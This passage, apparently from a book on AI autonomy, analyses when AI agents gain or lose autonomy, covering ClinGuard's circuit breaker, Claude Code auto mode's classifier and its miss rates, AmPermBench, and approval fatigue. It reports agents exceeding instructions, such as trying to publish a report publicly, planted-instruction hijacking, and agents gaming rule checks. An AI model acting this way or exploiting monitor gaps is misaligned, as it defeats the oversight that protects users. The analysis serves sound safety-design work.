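Even if Nolla's first 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could be well above zero. If each patient independently has a probability p of such an event, the probability of no events in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the event rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

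The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500. After the programmer's dozen harmless commands, it is about 22%. (For such a small number the approximation is rough, so this is the exact figure.)

A gate that requires zero serious events can let a fairly dangerous system through. If one patient in 100 suffered a serious event, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients would be 61%. Lowering the upper bound on the event rate to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without an event. The agreement target leaves similar uncertainty. If physicians disagree with 5 prescriptions in 100, which just meets Nolla's threshold, the true disagreement rate could be about 10%.

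The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Fadul told KSL that the service may one day accept patients as young as 13, and mentioned urinary tract infections and influenza as other possible uses. Results from five hundred adults with acne would provide little evidence about any of these. Similarly, a thousand safe test runs provide little evidence that an agent can deploy code safely.

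Strictly, a new model version restarts the count at zero, because the old cases came from a different system. The old record may still be informative if the update was small, but someone has to show that it was. For this reason, the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could lapse when the model changes.

Even if the task and model stay the same, a clean record means only that nobody noticed an error. If reviewers notice a fraction d of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If they miss half, the bound doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. If they noticed only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the bound would be 22% after 100 cases. Physicians checking acne prescriptions may well do much better than that, but nobody can know the bound without estimating how much they miss.

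The cases may not be independent either. If the system misreads one skin condition, it will probably misread it in every patient who has it. A hundred similar patients then provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

Widening autonomy also slows the collection of new evidence. In Nolla's third stage, 500 more patients would yield only about 50 routinely reviewed cases, and finding no errors in those would put an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate. Physicians will also see every reported side effect. These reports should reveal a treatment that irritates the skin, but they are less likely to reveal a wrong diagnosis that the patient has no reason to question.

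### Whether widening should need a human

In *The Digital Apprentice*, demotion is automatic but promotion needs a person. The main argument for this difference is that a mistaken promotion can do more harm. It removes the person who might have noticed the problem, and the resulting harm may be permanent. After a mistaken demotion, a human is closer to the work and can notice that the extra supervision is unnecessary. A failing system may also have to lose autonomy within seconds, while a promotion can usually wait until someone has read the evidence.

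Security is another reason to let an agent lower its own autonomy level but not raise it. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and those instructions might cause it to raise its level if it can. With an agent that can only lower its level, the attacker can still make it stop and ask, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous.

The objection is that narrowing an AI system's autonomy needlessly also does harm. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that people face long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. If a patient has to wait for a dermatologist because an AI tool went back to full review, a count of the tool's errors won't include that harm. Narrowing autonomy can even weaken supervision. According to Anthropic, fatigue from permission prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto to bypass the checks entirely. In physical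 systems, a sudden reduction in autonomy can itself be dangerous. For example, it would cause the lifting robot in *ARC-2* to leave a patient in the air.

False alarms also add up. A sound skill with a 5% chance of demotion in each window has a 64% chance of at least one demotion in 20 windows. Each demotion is automatic, but a person has to promote the skill again, so it may spend much of its time at a lower level than its performance justifies.

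This objection is a stronger argument against oversensitive triggers than against requiring a human to approve more autonomy. An organisation can respond to it without letting the system promote itself. It can raise the demotion threshold, respond to a weak signal by sampling more of the work instead of reviewing all of it, or make sure that someone looks at a demotion promptly.

How long to wait before giving a system more autonomy depends on how much time review takes and how much harm an error would do. Suppose that a review takes three minutes and catches every error, and that an error takes five hours to fix. Review then saves time only if more than 1% of cases contain an error. A run of 100 cases without an error is too short to rule out a rate that high, but a run of 500 is long enough. If an error could cause a permanent injury, the acceptable rate might be far too low for 500 cases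 to confirm.

Even when a human must approve more autonomy, that person may not have looked at any evidence. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" meets the requirement without knowing what later commands will do. A developer who changes a default also meets it, on behalf of users who may not have noticed. The requirement protects people better if whoever grants the autonomy must first see a record for the same task and model version. Utah's plan for Nolla partly does this, since the state must approve each new stage in writing and the permission lapses after a year unless the parties extend it.

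## Moves toward more supervision that the system starts

A system can reduce its own autonomy by asking a human to make a decision, or by returning to a level at which a human must approve its actions. It usually needs no permission to do this, so the difficulty is choosing when. It has to ask often enough to avoid making serious mistakes alone, but not so often that people can no longer give its questions enough attention.

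The same reasoning about downsides applies when a system asks about one action and when it narrows its own autonomy, although asking does not itself narrow that autonomy. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single action.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent will act rightly with probability p, an error causes a loss L, and asking a human costs c. If the agent acts alone, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never refuses a correct action, the only cost is c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

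(1 − p)L > c

If a wrong command costs $500 to repair and a question takes up $2 of the programmer's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 2/500, or 0.4% (p below 0.996). Even an agent that is right 99% of the time should ask, because acting alone would cost $5 on average.

Real reviewers miss errors. If the reviewer catches only a share r of them, asking costs c and still leaves an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − r)L. The test becomes

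(1 − p)rL > c

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With r = 0.136, the threshold falls from 0.996 to about 0.971. The agent that is right 99 times in 100 should go ahead without asking, because asking would cost $2 and prevent only 68 cents of expected loss.

That agent is no safer than it was before. Acting alone still costs $5 per action on average, and a better reviewer could prevent most of that loss. When r is low, it is therefore better to find another reviewer, or to reduce L by keeping the agent in a sandbox or under version control, than to accept fewer questions.

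The test also applies to a change of level if p is the average probability of error over a run of actions. A return to full approval is then worthwhile when more than 0.4% of the agent's actions are wrong if the reviewer is perfect, or more than 2.9% if the reviewer performs like the testers.

### Waiting for an answer

The formula assumes that the human answers immediately. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied what happens when the human may answer late or never. Their research group at the University of Southern California had given each member a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer the user for a presentation, or order lunch.

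The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a time limit, so Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer.

Performance improved, but the agents still made some bad errors. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. A third postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times. A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give when another question went unanswered.

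Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single decision to ask or act was too rigid. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and what happens next. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. Another step, D, gains time by changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing a meeting. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and finally makes the decision itself.

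To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. A decision made at time t is worth its quality Q minus the cost W(t) of having waited that long. If P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment, and the agent takes over at time T, the expected utility of asking first is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_agent(T) − W(T)] × ∫ₜ₌ₜ∞ P(t) dt, with the last integral running from T to infinity.

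The first part covers answers that arrive by time T, and the second covers the agent's own decision, weighted by the chance that no answer has arrived by then.

Whether five minutes is long enough for a user to answer depends on where the user is. Users at their workstations took five minutes on average to answer, and users with a handheld device took an hour. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume for these estimates, 63% of users at a workstation answer within five minutes, compared with 8% of users with a handheld device. When the user doesn't answer in time, Friday decides. How much harm this does depends on how much better the user's judgment is than Friday's.

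The expected wait also affects whether the agent should ask. Suppose each minute of delay costs $1 in the earlier example. With a perfect reviewer who answers in five minutes on average, a question costs $7, and the value of p below which the agent should ask falls to 0.986. If the answer takes an hour, the question costs $62 and the threshold falls to 0.876.

After asking a human to decide, an agent should take the decision back when the harm from waiting longer would outweigh the benefit of the human's better judgment. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and a reply stays equally likely, that balance never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A coding agent stopped at a prompt overnight is often close to this case, since the unfinished work gets no worse. When ten people are waiting in a meeting room, the harm grows quickly, and most of the best strategies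 for the assistant Friday ended with it making the decision itself. A car that gets no answer from its driver can't just keep waiting, so it needs a fallback such as stopping.

When Friday takes the decision back, it increases its own autonomy, and no human approves this at the time. Users of the later version could restrict it in advance, for example by forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting or to move any meeting to lunchtime.

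That version chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a model for choosing each step based on what may follow from it. Ten people used it between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were late or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes alone. People and assistants both took part in the decisions, but these counts don't measure how often either was right.

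### What can trigger a request

Scerri and colleagues describe earlier systems that handed over control when uncertainty was high, when there was a risk of serious harm, or when a task was beyond the agent's abilities. The first condition concerns p and the second concerns L. Other triggers use evidence from many actions to test whether an earlier estimate of p still holds.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a design from Duke University, combines several of these moves. It proposes a supervisory layer for agents that coordinate hospital care, such as by arranging a patient's transfer to a nursing facility. The agent drafts each step, and a separate set of fixed rules approves it, returns it for revision, or blocks it and sends it to a person.

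| Trigger | What it responds to | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A likely error in this decision | ClinGuard returns or escalates an uncertain reading of a clinical note | The system can be confident and wrong |
| Risky or irreversible action | The size of the possible loss | ClinGuard keeps high-risk clinical orders as drafts until a clinician signs | The harm may depend on facts the action does not reveal |
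| Leaving tested conditions | Past results that may no longer apply | ClinGuard sends a person the case of a patient who leaves against medical advice | Someone must define the tested conditions |
| Repeated refusals | An agent that is stuck, or keeps trying something unwanted | Claude Code's auto mode returns to human approval after three refusals in a row | Mistaken refusals count too |
| Falling performance | A higher error rate over many cases | ClinGuard lowers an agent's level after a run of near-misses | Some errors must happen first |

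A confidence trigger follows the formula most directly, but it requires a system that can detect when it may be wrong. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests whether coding agents ask for clarification, describes an agent that was asked to "organize" some data and arbitrarily sorted it in ascending order. No confidence threshold would have helped, because the agent did not recognise the word as ambiguous.

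The confidence cutoff also has to suit the stakes. Wu and colleagues start with a cutoff of 0.9 and expect 0.95 or more for irreversible or urgent actions. If asking a reviewer costs $2 and the reviewer is always right, a cutoff of 0.9 suits an error that costs $20, and 0.95 suits one that costs $40. Many hospital errors cost far more. This comparison is rough, because the confidence applies to one reading of a note and other checks follow. Still, it suggests that the final cutoffs may need to be much higher. Wu and colleagues plan to adjust them for each task before the system acts alone.

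A risk trigger works even if the agent is overconfident, because it depends on the kind of action, but it also interrupts harmless work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that decide which permissions an agent receives for a task. A strict classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. A more permissive one did so in 11%, but left the agent with more unneeded risky permissions.

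Once a system leaves its tested conditions, its confidence and past error rate are no longer reliable. ClinGuard therefore treats any situation its rules do not cover as an exception for a person to handle. If the rules omit many ordinary situations, staff will get many exceptions, which Wu and colleagues warn could tire them.

### ClinGuard's circuit breaker

Falling performance is the only trigger in the table that directly measures whether the whole arrangement is working. In ClinGuard, a circuit breaker responds to falling performance by automatically lowering an agent's autonomy and sending the remaining work to human review.

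The design has three levels. At Level 0, known as shadow mode, the agent drafts actions but none are carried out. At Level 1, a human approves each action. At Level 2, the agent can act alone on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. The hospital sets the level separately for each type of task and hospital unit.

Some signals come from a single case, such as an overdue reply, a failed delivery or a cluster of blocked proposals. The monitor evaluates these as they arrive, and the level is meant to drop within seconds. Other signals appear only across many cases, such as a change in the kind of data coming in, worse results for one group of patients, or signs that staff are tiring of alerts. Either kind can lower the level, but only a signal from a single case can stop an action already under way.

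For the slower signals, ClinGuard uses a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control that separates a lasting change from one bad day. In its standard form, the monitor keeps a running total S. After each period it adds the number of errors x, subtracts the normal number b and a small allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − b − k)

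The alarm goes off when S passes a limit. Suppose two errors a day are normal, the allowance is one and the limit is five. A single day with six errors raises S from zero to three, and three normal days bring it back to zero. Three days in a row with five errors each raise it to two, four and then six, which sets off the alarm even though none of those days had as many as six errors.

Unusually good results can also raise an alarm. If every proposal suddenly starts passing the rules, though the rules haven't changed, the agent may have learned to satisfy them without doing the work properly. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the pattern of approvals with the unit's baseline from shadow mode, and remeasure that baseline whenever the model or the rules change.

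Evidence for the breaker is still limited. A prototype exists, but no one has tested its downgrade triggers in live care. On a workstation, the breaker for blocked proposals took 0.472 milliseconds to act once triggered, but this test did not show whether it would trigger at the right time.

The tests of the underlying checks are more informative. Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or an out-of-date view of the patient's data, into proposals based on synthetic and real patient records. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of 500 in the real one. A fault counted as caught only if the right check reacted to it and did not react to the unaltered proposal. However, Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checks' specification, so errors that nobody anticipated may be harder to catch.

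No proposal in these tests received final approval, partly because required forms were missing from the records. The tests therefore cannot measure how often the system would interrupt a sound request. A planned trial at Duke would introduce the system unit by unit, starting in shadow mode, and would measure delays, rework and near-misses.

### How auto mode returns control

Claude Code's auto mode has been in wide use since 2026, and its trigger for returning control is much simpler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the route of each action:

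1. Actions that only read or search run at once, as do those that match a narrow rule the user has saved.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place. This includes shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent. In a quick first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, and its instructions favour blocking.
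4. If the first stage objects, a second stage examines the same action again, this time reasoning about it before deciding.
5. A refusal goes back to the agent with the reason. The agent's instructions are to respect the boundary and look for a safer way to do the work.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the decision returns to the human.

Only the last step narrows the agent's autonomy. A single refusal changes what the agent does next, but the classifier still reviews later actions in the user's place. Anthropic chose this arrangement so that a mistaken refusal would lead to one retry instead of stopping a long job. In one internal case, the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and Anthropic reports that the user then had to choose what to do.

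When nobody was present to ask, the original design ended the process after the third or twentieth refusal. This fallback was severe because it stopped all unfinished work. Anthropic's later documentation describes a milder behaviour, in which the agent continues without the blocked action. This allows the rest of an overnight job to proceed, but it leaves an agent that has been refused several times working unsupervised, whereas ending the process stops an agent that keeps attempting something harmful.

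The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also does not read the results of earlier actions, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, it may lack information about what an action would affect. If the agent proposes to cancel a numbered job, for example, the classifier cannot look up who owns it.

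A checker can also fail. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal, and ClinGuard authorises nothing if it cannot verify its rules or write to its log. These defaults prevent a fault in the checker from giving the agent more autonomy unnoticed, but work may stop whenever the checker fails.

### Error rates in ordinary use

In March 2026, Anthropic gave error rates from three sets of actions.

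| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Without it, auto mode would interrupt about one harmless action in twelve. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 independent actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, so the agent needs a way to continue after one.

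The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic needed real sessions in which an agent had attempted something dangerous. It collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and they may be harder for the classifier to catch too.

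In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

It can be worth running an automated check far more often than asking a human. Suppose the check costs one cent, catches 83% of errors, and wastes $2 each time it refuses a correct action, which happens 0.4% of the time. It then costs about 1.8 cents per action in total. With L still at $500, the check pays for itself whenever p is below about 0.99996. This is a good reason to check nearly every consequential command automatically, as long as the check also catches 83% of errors in the work at hand.

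Later tests were adversarial. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions failed under auto mode. That result is mostly due to the models rather than the classifier, since the latest Claude models were hijacked in only 0.09% of attempts without it.

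### Why ambiguous tasks are so much harder

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which an agent must cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" under a certain ticket number, while jobs with very similar names belong to other people. An answer key lists what the agent may act on.

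The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that went beyond what the answer key permitted, a miss rate of 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Some of the 253 were file edits that auto mode allows without using the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it allowed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

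Auto mode still helped slightly: the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when it ran with no checks. In tasks that involved live systems, the classifier blocked more forbidden actions than in low-risk settings, but its rate of mistaken refusals also rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

The 81.0% is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where a dangerous action often looks dangerous. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the same command may be right for one task and wrong for another. Recognising destructive commands helps a classifier little here, since nearly every task requires one.

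In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents, including Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded what each agent's checker did (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Agent | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
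| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three showed a statistically significant difference between how often the checker blocked forbidden actions and how often it blocked permitted ones. On these tasks, a refusal was therefore weak evidence that the agent had gone too far. The Claude Code sample is also small enough for chance to affect the results. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, the checker missed 10 of them in one run and 16 in another.

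Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, the answer key might forbid deleting a colleague's files when the user had only asked the agent to remove old files. Ji and colleagues had described their key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but the rerun suggests that it often included limits the request did not state. This makes the misses more understandable, though they could still cause harm.

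*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests how agents handle authority inside companies, shows why a checker cannot solve such cases just by reading the text more carefully. Its tasks come in pairs, one authorised and one not, and the initial text is identical in 140 of the 142 pairs. A checker that always gives the same answer to the same text must get one task in each identical pair wrong. A checker that blocks at random with probability q has a q(1 − q) chance of getting both right, which is at most one in four.

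Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Mistaken refusals also fell, to 3% or less. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules in view, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

When the rules were missing, more information about the targets did not reduce misses overall. The fact that a job belongs to someone else helps a checker only if the checker is also told that the user meant to spare other people's jobs. Once the rules were explicit, adding the results of earlier commands cut the average miss rate in a common test procedure from 9% to 2%.

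A stronger model was not a substitute either. When Claude Opus 5.5 was the checker, it declined to answer every second-stage request, and Claude Code counted each missing answer as a refusal. This lowered Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but in a separate set of 224 permitted actions, mistaken refusals rose from 23 to 134.

The added rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy programmer's instructions seldom are. The experiment does not measure how many questions an agent would need to ask to get them. It suggests, though, that one question about limits at the start of a task may help more than several about individual commands later, because the answer improves every decision that follows.

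Missed errors also weaken the trigger for returning control, because repeated refusals are a useful sign of trouble only if the classifier can recognise the trouble. Suppose an agent attempts three dangerous actions in a row and the classifier judges each independently. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance that it refuses all three, and so brings back the human, is 57%. If it misses 54%, the chance is about 10%.

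### Switching back and forth

A system that can both lose and regain autonomy may switch back and forth repeatedly even though nothing important has changed. Each switch to more supervision interrupts someone, and people who see many pointless switches may stop taking them seriously.

Repeated switching between more and less autonomy is usually caused by a single threshold close to the system's normal performance. Suppose 5% of a skill's outputs need correction. After every 50 outputs, the system gets more autonomy if there were two corrections or fewer, and less if there were three or more. By chance alone, the first outcome has a probability of 54% and the second 46%, so the level will change after about half of all reviews even though the skill is no better or worse.

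Engineers prevent this by setting separate thresholds for the two directions, which is called hysteresis. A thermostat may switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 to avoid switching repeatedly around 20. In the example, the system could lose autonomy after six or more corrections and regain it only after one or none. The level would then change about once in 15 reviews.

Setting the thresholds further apart makes the system slower to react to a real decline. If the correction rate rises to 8%, the system reduces its autonomy after an average of 1.3 reviews with the single threshold and almost five with the separate thresholds. Where errors have serious consequences, it is safer to keep a low threshold for losing autonomy and set a stricter one for regaining it. The system will then spend more time under supervision, but it will not keep switching back and forth.

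The other common remedy is a waiting period. After its autonomy is reduced, the system stays at the lower level for a set time or number of cases, however good its results. The delay should apply only to regaining autonomy. Similarly, ClinGuard's circuit breaker can lower a level within seconds, but a change to the rules must pass tests and a review in shadow mode before it can support more autonomy.

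Auto mode has no comparable delay, since one approval ends a pause. If the agent still needs something the classifier blocks, the session can soon pause again. The programmer can then switch to Manual for the rest of the task or state the missing permission.

Friday's 50 postponements were a related failure. Each five-minute delay was reasonable given what the assistant had learned, but the assistant did not evaluate the series as a whole. In response, Scerri and colleagues had it plan several steps ahead, so that one longer delay could replace many short ones, and made the penalty for delaying grow with each postponement. They also barred Friday from postponing a meeting more than three times.

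## Moves that a human starts, and whether the human is ready

The programmer with the failing tests stopped the agent over a stray edit, although the agent had not asked for help. A good outcome in such cases depends on whether the person is watching, recognises the trouble and can take over the work, whereas the outcome of a system's request for help depends first on what triggers the system to ask.

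### Interruptions and overrides

An interruption halts a system while it is working. In an override, a human's own decision or action replaces the system's, as when a driver brakes while cruise control is on. Software has overrides too. For example, auto mode's classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and Anthropic tells users who still want to do this to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An interruption or override need not be a transition, since the system may then continue at the same level of autonomy.

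When a system asks for approval, it shows the person the proposed action and waits. A person who interrupts has to decide when to step in and work out what the system is doing while it keeps running. If nobody responds to an approval prompt, the action usually doesn't happen, whereas an agent working alone carries on unless someone interrupts it.

Human-started moves are also harder to time. When a car asks its driver to take over, researchers can measure the delay from the request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of ordinary driving, points out that many interventions in Level 2 cars have no request to measure from. It therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the logged disengagement. That interval can't show when the driver noticed a problem, or how long the problem had existed by then.

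### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interruptions across many coding sessions. It draws on millions of interactions from two sources in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Through the public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude, they could see only single tool calls, such as running code or sending a message.

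Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so no action needed a human's approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

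"Experience" here means heavy use over a few months. Both trends cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so someone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

Most turns left little time to step in, since the median turn took about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose steadily and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while many new users were joining.

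Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because work can improve as interventions fall, a rise in interventions does not by itself show better supervision.

Claude also sorted the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common ones.

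| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
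| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of the interruptions supplied a correction or missing context. Many of the others required users to pay little attention to the agent's work. For example, users can tell that an agent is hanging without reading its output, and those who interrupt because they have had enough help may not have found anything wrong.

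On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model can recognise its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

In the API data, a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because it found in manual checks that Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. But a customer may have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

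### Whether experienced users are watching

Anthropic explains the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic regards as a form of active monitoring. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The data do not show whether anyone was watching those turns.

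Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also had to approve every action by default at the time, so some of the move to auto-approval may only reflect people changing a setting they disliked. Selection could also matter, because people who reach 750 sessions in five months may have worked differently from the start.

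The change of method could also raise the interruption rate without anyone becoming more attentive. Suppose that users at every stage of experience are three times as likely to interrupt a turn in an auto-approved session as in any other. If the share of auto-approved sessions doubles from 20% to 40%, an interruption rate of 5% rises to only 6.4%. For the rate to reach 9% this way, users would have to interrupt auto-approved turns about 21 times as often as other turns. These figures assume that both kinds of session have equally many turns, and Anthropic does not give separate rates for them. Something else probably changed too, but it could have been the difficulty of the tasks as easily as the users' attention.

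A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Interrupting 9% of turns is good supervision if those are the only turns that go wrong, but not if 30% do.

The data also come from one company's models, and mostly from one product that people use to develop software. A programmer can test code before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. Claude produced the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them against the underlying conversations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and it argues from these findings that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

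The findings may already describe an unusual period, because the study ended before Anthropic introduced auto mode, which is now the default for most individual users. Someone who starts in auto mode may never have to approve each action, as the study's users did when they began.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Measuring supervision properly requires a known error, such as the dangerous command that each of the 1,053 paid testers saw in Anthropic's experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the prompt.

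The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so both caught the same 137 commands and missed the same 110.

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review after the classifier would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This estimate is rough, and the real benefit could be larger, because a person who saw only the commands the classifier allowed might pay more attention to each.

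The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, where an error costs $500 and a question costs $2, asking is worthwhile at the start of a session if the chance of an error is above 2.4%. After 50 prompts, that chance has to be above 8%. An agent that asks about harmless commands therefore makes its later questions less useful.

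Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous prompt. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the dangerous one after many others may have been less careful from the start.

The experiment also has larger limits. Anthropic develops the product, commissioned the study and published the results when it announced auto mode as the default. The testers had little to lose and may have assumed that the test environment was safe, but knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful. For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own code. However, they would have to catch about six and a half times as many to match the classifier, so it would probably still catch more of them in a more realistic test.

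That advantage applies to commands whose text alone shows they are dangerous. Auto mode let most of the forbidden actions through on AmPermBench, where the same command could be right for one target and wrong for another. The experiment with the testers made no comparison of that kind, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands they refused.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject more of them because a plan depends on what the user wants, which the user is well placed to judge.

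A permission prompt often lacks the facts a person needs to judge a command. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 40,000 plays of a game about approving agents' commands. Players missed a third of the threats, far fewer than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because people who play such a game expect danger. Some prompts had no clear answer. For example, a command that reads a shell configuration file is harmless for some users but exposes the passwords of those who store them there. The agent has no information about which kind of user it has, so its prompt gives even a careful reader no warning.

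### Why taking over is hard

Someone who notices trouble may still be unable to deal with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

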